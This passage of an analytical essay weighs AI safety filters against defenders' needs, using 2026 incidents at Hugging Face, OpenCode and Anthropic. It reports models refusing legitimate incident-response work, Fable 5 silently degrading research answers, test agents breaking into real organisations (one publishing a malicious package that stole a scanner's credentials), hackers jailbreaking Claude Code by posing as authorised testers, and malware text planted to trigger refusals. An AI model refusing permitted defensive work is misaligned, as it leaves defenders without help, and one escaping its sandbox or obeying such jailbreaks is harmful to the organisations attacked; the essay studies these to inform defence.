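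Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes the investigation. The staff first submitted a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker to commercial models that run on the providers' servers. The log was full of real attack commands and hostile code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anybody can download and run, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They say AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days.

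The disclosure did not name the models that refused. On 27 July, Hugging Face identified them as Claude Opus and Fable in a longer technical timeline, which is summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Anthropic makes both models, so the case doesn't show how other companies' filters would have treated the same log. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, an essay that its author says Claude helped to draft, adds that the two models refused "a large part" of the work. Neither account gives a number of requests.

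It is also unclear whether the refusals delayed anything important. In *The safety penalty*, an essay for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) says switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but he does not say by how long. The software developer Schmalbach points out that Hugging Face did not claim in its first disclosure that the refusals delayed containment.

The order of events suggests that the filters didn't delay the response much. According to extracts from the timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, staff obtained the attacker's log while they were already acting to stop the intrusion, so they could not have asked a model to analyse it earlier. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company also used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to detect the attack, but Hugging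 Face's disclosure mentions the model only for the later analysis.

A delay after containment can still do harm. The attacker had split, scrambled and compressed its data, and a simple search of the log found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys. GLM-5.2 helped decode the rest. Until a company knows which keys an attacker has, it can't be sure it has cancelled all of them. Hugging Face reduced that risk by replacing keys more widely as a precaution. The accounts establish that there was extra work at a bad moment, but nobody has measured how much.

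By using its own machines, Hugging Face also avoided sending the log's working passwords to an outside company, which would have been risky even if the filters had let them through.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but others used it to argue against them. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that the filters had "impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine hostile code during an attack. He gains if defenders choose open models, because his business is built on them, but the timeline includes a screenshot of the error message that supports his account.

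The attack itself is a reason to keep filters. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards in the attacker's model that were meant to prevent this kind of hacking, and two companies then spent weeks dealing with the results. However, the same kind of safeguard in the defender's model hindered the defender.

### OpenCode and the "safety penalty"

A second company reported the same problem three months later. On the night of 16 October 2026, someone broke into a service run by OpenCode, a popular programming agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the breach affected 1.4% of the service's users and may have exposed their access keys for other companies' AI models.

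*해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, the Korean broadcaster SBS's summary of an Axios report, relays OpenCode co-creator Dax Raad's account of a 48-hour attack, during which his team ran its own AI agents continuously in response. The models helped at first but started to refuse when the investigation reached code that might be malicious. The account is based on Raad's social media posts and doesn't include the number of failed requests or the amount of time the team lost.

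An AI model's refusal halfway through an investigation can be more disruptive than one at the start, because by then the team has organised its work around the model. Hugging Face had to move its whole analysis to a different model.

Refusals of this kind also occur outside emergencies. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in an AI newsletter, describes how Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

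Bianco calls the general problem the "safety penalty". He argues that most security teams can't afford to build and run the best models, so they depend on a few providers. When a provider's filter refuses a request, an analyst has to do the work by hand. Attackers avoid the penalty by choosing a model with fewer restrictions. Bianco cites Campbell and colleagues as evidence of the refusals. He adds that open-weight models have nearly caught up, so defenders now accept restrictions without getting a much better model.

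Talos sells help with responding to attacks, which gives it an interest in the subject. The last step of Bianco's argument applies to defenders as well as attackers. If open-weight models are nearly as good as commercial ones, a filter on a commercial model withholds little from attackers, but a defender who keeps an open model ready also loses little. The worse the open models are, the more the filter withholds from attackers and the more its refusals hurt defenders.

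The remaining disadvantage for defenders is timing. An attacker chooses a model before starting, whereas a defender may discover the refusals during an emergency. Preparation largely removes that difference. Bianco advises teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback, and OffSeq's *The safety penalty* lists private hosting among his options. Hugging Face could switch quickly because it works with open models every day, but a small company may not have the hardware or staff to do the same.

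Schmalbach recommends rehearsing the whole analysis with realistic hostile material, because cleaned-up sample logs may never trigger the filter. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. DENIC's tests with one hardware module were similarly unrepresentative of real use.

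### What the providers say in reply

AI companies say they have to restrict their strongest models to keep attackers from using them. There is good evidence that attackers want to. Tech Times' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak the Same Day Google Confirmed the First AI-Built Zero-Day* (2026) describes an attack program that Google believes criminals wrote with AI. The program bypassed the second login step on a widely used administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google stopped the plan by warning the tool's maker, so the case doesn't show that filters work.

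A filter failed in an earlier case. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that began in September 2025. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, and the model did 80–90% of the work. The hackers got past its safeguards by disguising their commands and presenting the operation as legitimate security testing. Anthropic says only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded and that it closed the accounts once it discovered them.

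A monitor or an investigator ended that campaign after the filter had let it through. As a cover story, the hackers made the same claim of authorisation as the competition students.

The best figures for direct evidence that filters block attacks come from two versions of one Anthropic product. Fable 5 is the public version, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is available only to selected partners. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time and Fable 5 never did, and it attributes Fable 5's failures to the filters. The effect is large, but it was measured on a test rather than against determined attackers.

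Even a successful block may only move an attack elsewhere. Bianco says that state-backed groups banned by providers switched to models on their own machines. The switch presumably slowed them down and may have left them with a worse model, which still helps their targets. But none of this shows how many attacks were prevented, so S in the formula for net harm is as uncertain here as it is for DNSSEC.

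### Access for verified defenders

Providers also offer defenders a way round the filters. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program give customers who pass a check a model that refuses less. WWT, a technology company that advises businesses on security, says in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* that the programmes cover authorised work such as taking apart hostile software, looking for weaknesses and checking patches. When OpenAI opened its programme in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied for their teams through an OpenAI representative.

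Verification lets a provider refuse fewer requests from security analysts while keeping the strict setting for everyone else.

The programmes did not help in time in either emergency. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access after the two companies made contact, but by then Hugging Face had begun containment and was analysing the attack with open models. OpenCode got access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for verified defenders, at most four days after the breach. SBS doesn't give the hour, but the breach happened on 16 October and Axios reported the access on 20 October. The 48-hour attack may have been over by the time OpenCode got access.

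Most applicants would probably wait longer for emergency access than Hugging Face and OpenCode did. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenCode has millions of users and a founder whose complaints attract attention. A hospital or a small software company would have neither advantage. It would need to apply before an attack, and many organisations won't think of applying until they are first refused.

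WWT also reports that some attackers now put text into their malware to make models refuse when defenders ask for help examining it. Zhang and colleagues had shown a similar attack on filters, but only in experiments. Verified access would help if it relaxed the filter that the text sets off. A model that runs on the defender's own machines without a separate filter gives an attacker less to exploit.

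### A weaker model answering in place of the one requested

A filter can also pass a flagged request to another model. When a filter on Fable 5 flags a request about hacking, for example, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Box says that users are told about the switch and that, according to Anthropic, it happens in under 5% of sessions. Security teams encounter it far more often. A researcher from the training organisation SANS reported that the filter passed requests about ordinary incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

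Anthropic at first gave users no notice of blocks and switches on requests that it suspected were about building advanced AI models. SuanNi's *From Claude Fable 5 Shutdown to GLM‑5.2 Full Release* relays users' complaints that Fable 5 silently did worse work on such research. On 11 June 2026, within days of the launch, Anthropic apologised for making the wrong trade-off. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that the company then made these blocks and switches visible.

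OpenAI had a similar dispute in September 2025, after ChatGPT began passing emotionally sensitive messages to a different model. Users noticed a change in tone, and OpenAI said they could ask ChatGPT which model was active, which helps only users who already suspect a switch.

Attackers can learn from a visible block which wording to change, so secrecy helps the defender. Fastly made the same point about firewall rules that attackers can probe. But Saltzer and Schroeder saw an advantage in refusals, because people notice them and complain, and a silent switch removes that advantage. A researcher who gets an open refusal can ask elsewhere, while one who gets a poor answer may conclude that an idea doesn't work, or that the model is bad at the subject, and base later decisions on that conclusion.

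Filters can also break outright. Providers publish little about such faults, so it is unknown how often they happen. A filter that failed open, letting everything through, would be especially hard to detect from outside, since legitimate users would only notice that the model had become more helpful.

### When the US government took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the day after Anthropic's apology, the US government used export controls to stop distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past the filters. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

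For customers, the order had the same effect as a filter that breaks and blocks every request. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied to vetted partners for defensive work. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that dozens of security leaders thought the order might weaken American defences. One of them, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, feared it would set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

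Many in the same profession had criticised the filters for being too strict. According to a letter from security leaders, covered in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), specialists were joking about them on launch day. Within a week, the government had judged the same filters too weak. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an argument that explains how the filters could draw both criticisms. The prompts in the Amazon report asked the model to find and fix bugs, which defenders do every day, and a developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing code.

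Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon for about two weeks, and says that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order kept very little from attackers, who could use those models instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the National Security Agency reportedly judged that users could remove some of Fable 5's filters.

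The government acted quickly, and the review came afterwards. That alone doesn't make the order a mistake. If officials had good reason to fear a serious attack, losing one model for two weeks was acceptable. But somebody could have run the comparison with other models in a day or two, and its result bore directly on whether withdrawing Fable 5 would protect anyone.

Fable 5 returned with stricter filters on programming and security requests. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* warns that the filters can also affect ordinary debugging, and reports that the model scored about 10 points lower overall on one benchmark than it had in June. The digest doesn't establish how much of the drop came from the filters. If most of it did, the episode also made the model less useful to programmers who had nothing to do with hacking.

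### Monitors, and the people who have to respond

Monitoring failures often involve people. Hugging Face, for example, discovered an intrusion when an AI system sorting through security data flagged it, but the alert did not reach the on-call staff promptly.

The two summaries of the technical timeline give different reasons. noze says that nobody had connected the separate warning signs, while Onyx Digital Intelligence says that the AI system connected them but didn't mark the alert as severe or wake the on-call team. The second version fits Hugging Face's own disclosure, in which the company says that the connected signals revealed the attack and promises that severe alerts will now reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

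About two thirds of the attacker's recorded actions took place on Saturday and Sunday, 11 and 12 July. A prompt call on Saturday might have prevented many of them. As with DENIC's unprocessed alerts, detection worked but the simpler step of getting a message to a person failed.

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice its agent's intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening. Reuters's sources said the company ran so many tests at once that staff struggled to keep up with the data. According to the sources, staff found the evidence in internal logs on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI disputed parts of the report without saying which.

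OpenAI says that its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but the team could still have found it late and not known at first what it meant. Willison, citing a later OpenAI video, says the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that existing safeguards failed.

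After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner believed the test machines had no internet connection, so neither was looking for attacks on outsiders. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

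In one of these cases, a safeguard let the attack in. A Claude model had published a malicious package in a public software library. A security company unconnected to the test ran a scanner that automatically installed new packages to check them for malware. When it installed this one, hidden code stole the company's credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's systems. The company would have been safer that day without the scanner, but this doesn't show that the scanner did more harm than good over the years.

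### Asking the user for permission

Many AI agents ask the user for approval before running a risky command. This makes the user the monitor, and users can become careless, as Axelsson described with security officers who get too many alarms. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts.

The figure is consistent with careless approval but doesn't prove it. Most of an agent's commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of them. To find out whether the prompts protect anyone, Anthropic would need to know how many of the harmful commands are among the 7% that users reject.

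Anthropic responded with an automatic mode in which a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to allow an action. In the company's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of a small sample of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 goes too far, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten bad actions in every 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones.

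Blocking five harmless actions for each bad one stopped is a good result if a block does little damage. Here the agent can usually try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it stops and asks the user, which could leave an overnight job unfinished. A session of 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent.

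The 17% that the classifier misses matters more for users who had been reading every prompt carefully. They may be less safe if they let the classifier decide and stop paying attention. Users who had been approving everything, or had switched the prompts off, are safer with it.

Another option is to reduce the number of decisions. Anthropic found in its own use that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work freely within those limits. Developers also have to be careful in using a monitor's verdicts, since training a model against its monitor can teach it to hide misbehaviour.

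### How far the comparison with internet infrastructure goes

AI filters and DNSSEC share a serious problem: the people who discover a wrongful refusal usually can't fix it. Visitors to .de sites could not correct DENIC's signatures, and Hugging Face's staff could not adjust Anthropic's filter, so both had to rely on somebody else to lift the check. Verified access can lift a filter's check for a customer, much as a negative trust anchor lifts a resolver's check for a domain. It takes longer to arrange, because the provider has to establish who the customer is, so it works best if the customer has already applied.

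When a provider tightens a filter, the change affects all of its customers, much as one faulty file from Cloudflare or CrowdStrike affected thousands of organisations. A staged rollout would catch a filter that blocks everybody, but it is less likely to catch one that blocks incident responders, because a trial on 1% of customers would include few of them, and hardly any who were under attack that day.

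Visible notices are useful in both fields. Cloudflare attached a code to .al answers showing that nobody was checking signatures, and Fable 5 displays a notice when a different model has answered. A wrong or missing notice leads people to look for the cause of a problem in the wrong place, as the error code from Cloudflare's resolver did during the .de outage.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to identifying and fixing errors. Everybody could agree that DENIC had made a mistake, and the outage ended when it published a correct zone. There is no such agreement that refusing Hugging Face's log was a mistake, because the requests contained real attack code and an attacker could have submitted the same material for a different purpose. Anthropic can reduce these refusals by learning more about its customers, as it reduced others by refining its Constitutional Classifiers, but no repair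 will end them all at once.

Users can also switch to another AI model, whereas a visitor who needs a particular .de site can't get it under another name. Being able to switch limits both the harm a refusal does to anyone with an alternative ready and the protection a filter provides. Someone who forges DNS answers has to get them past whichever resolver the victim uses, but an attacker who wants help from an AI model chooses the model. A filter at one provider therefore prevents only the harm that the attacker couldn't do with the next-best model.
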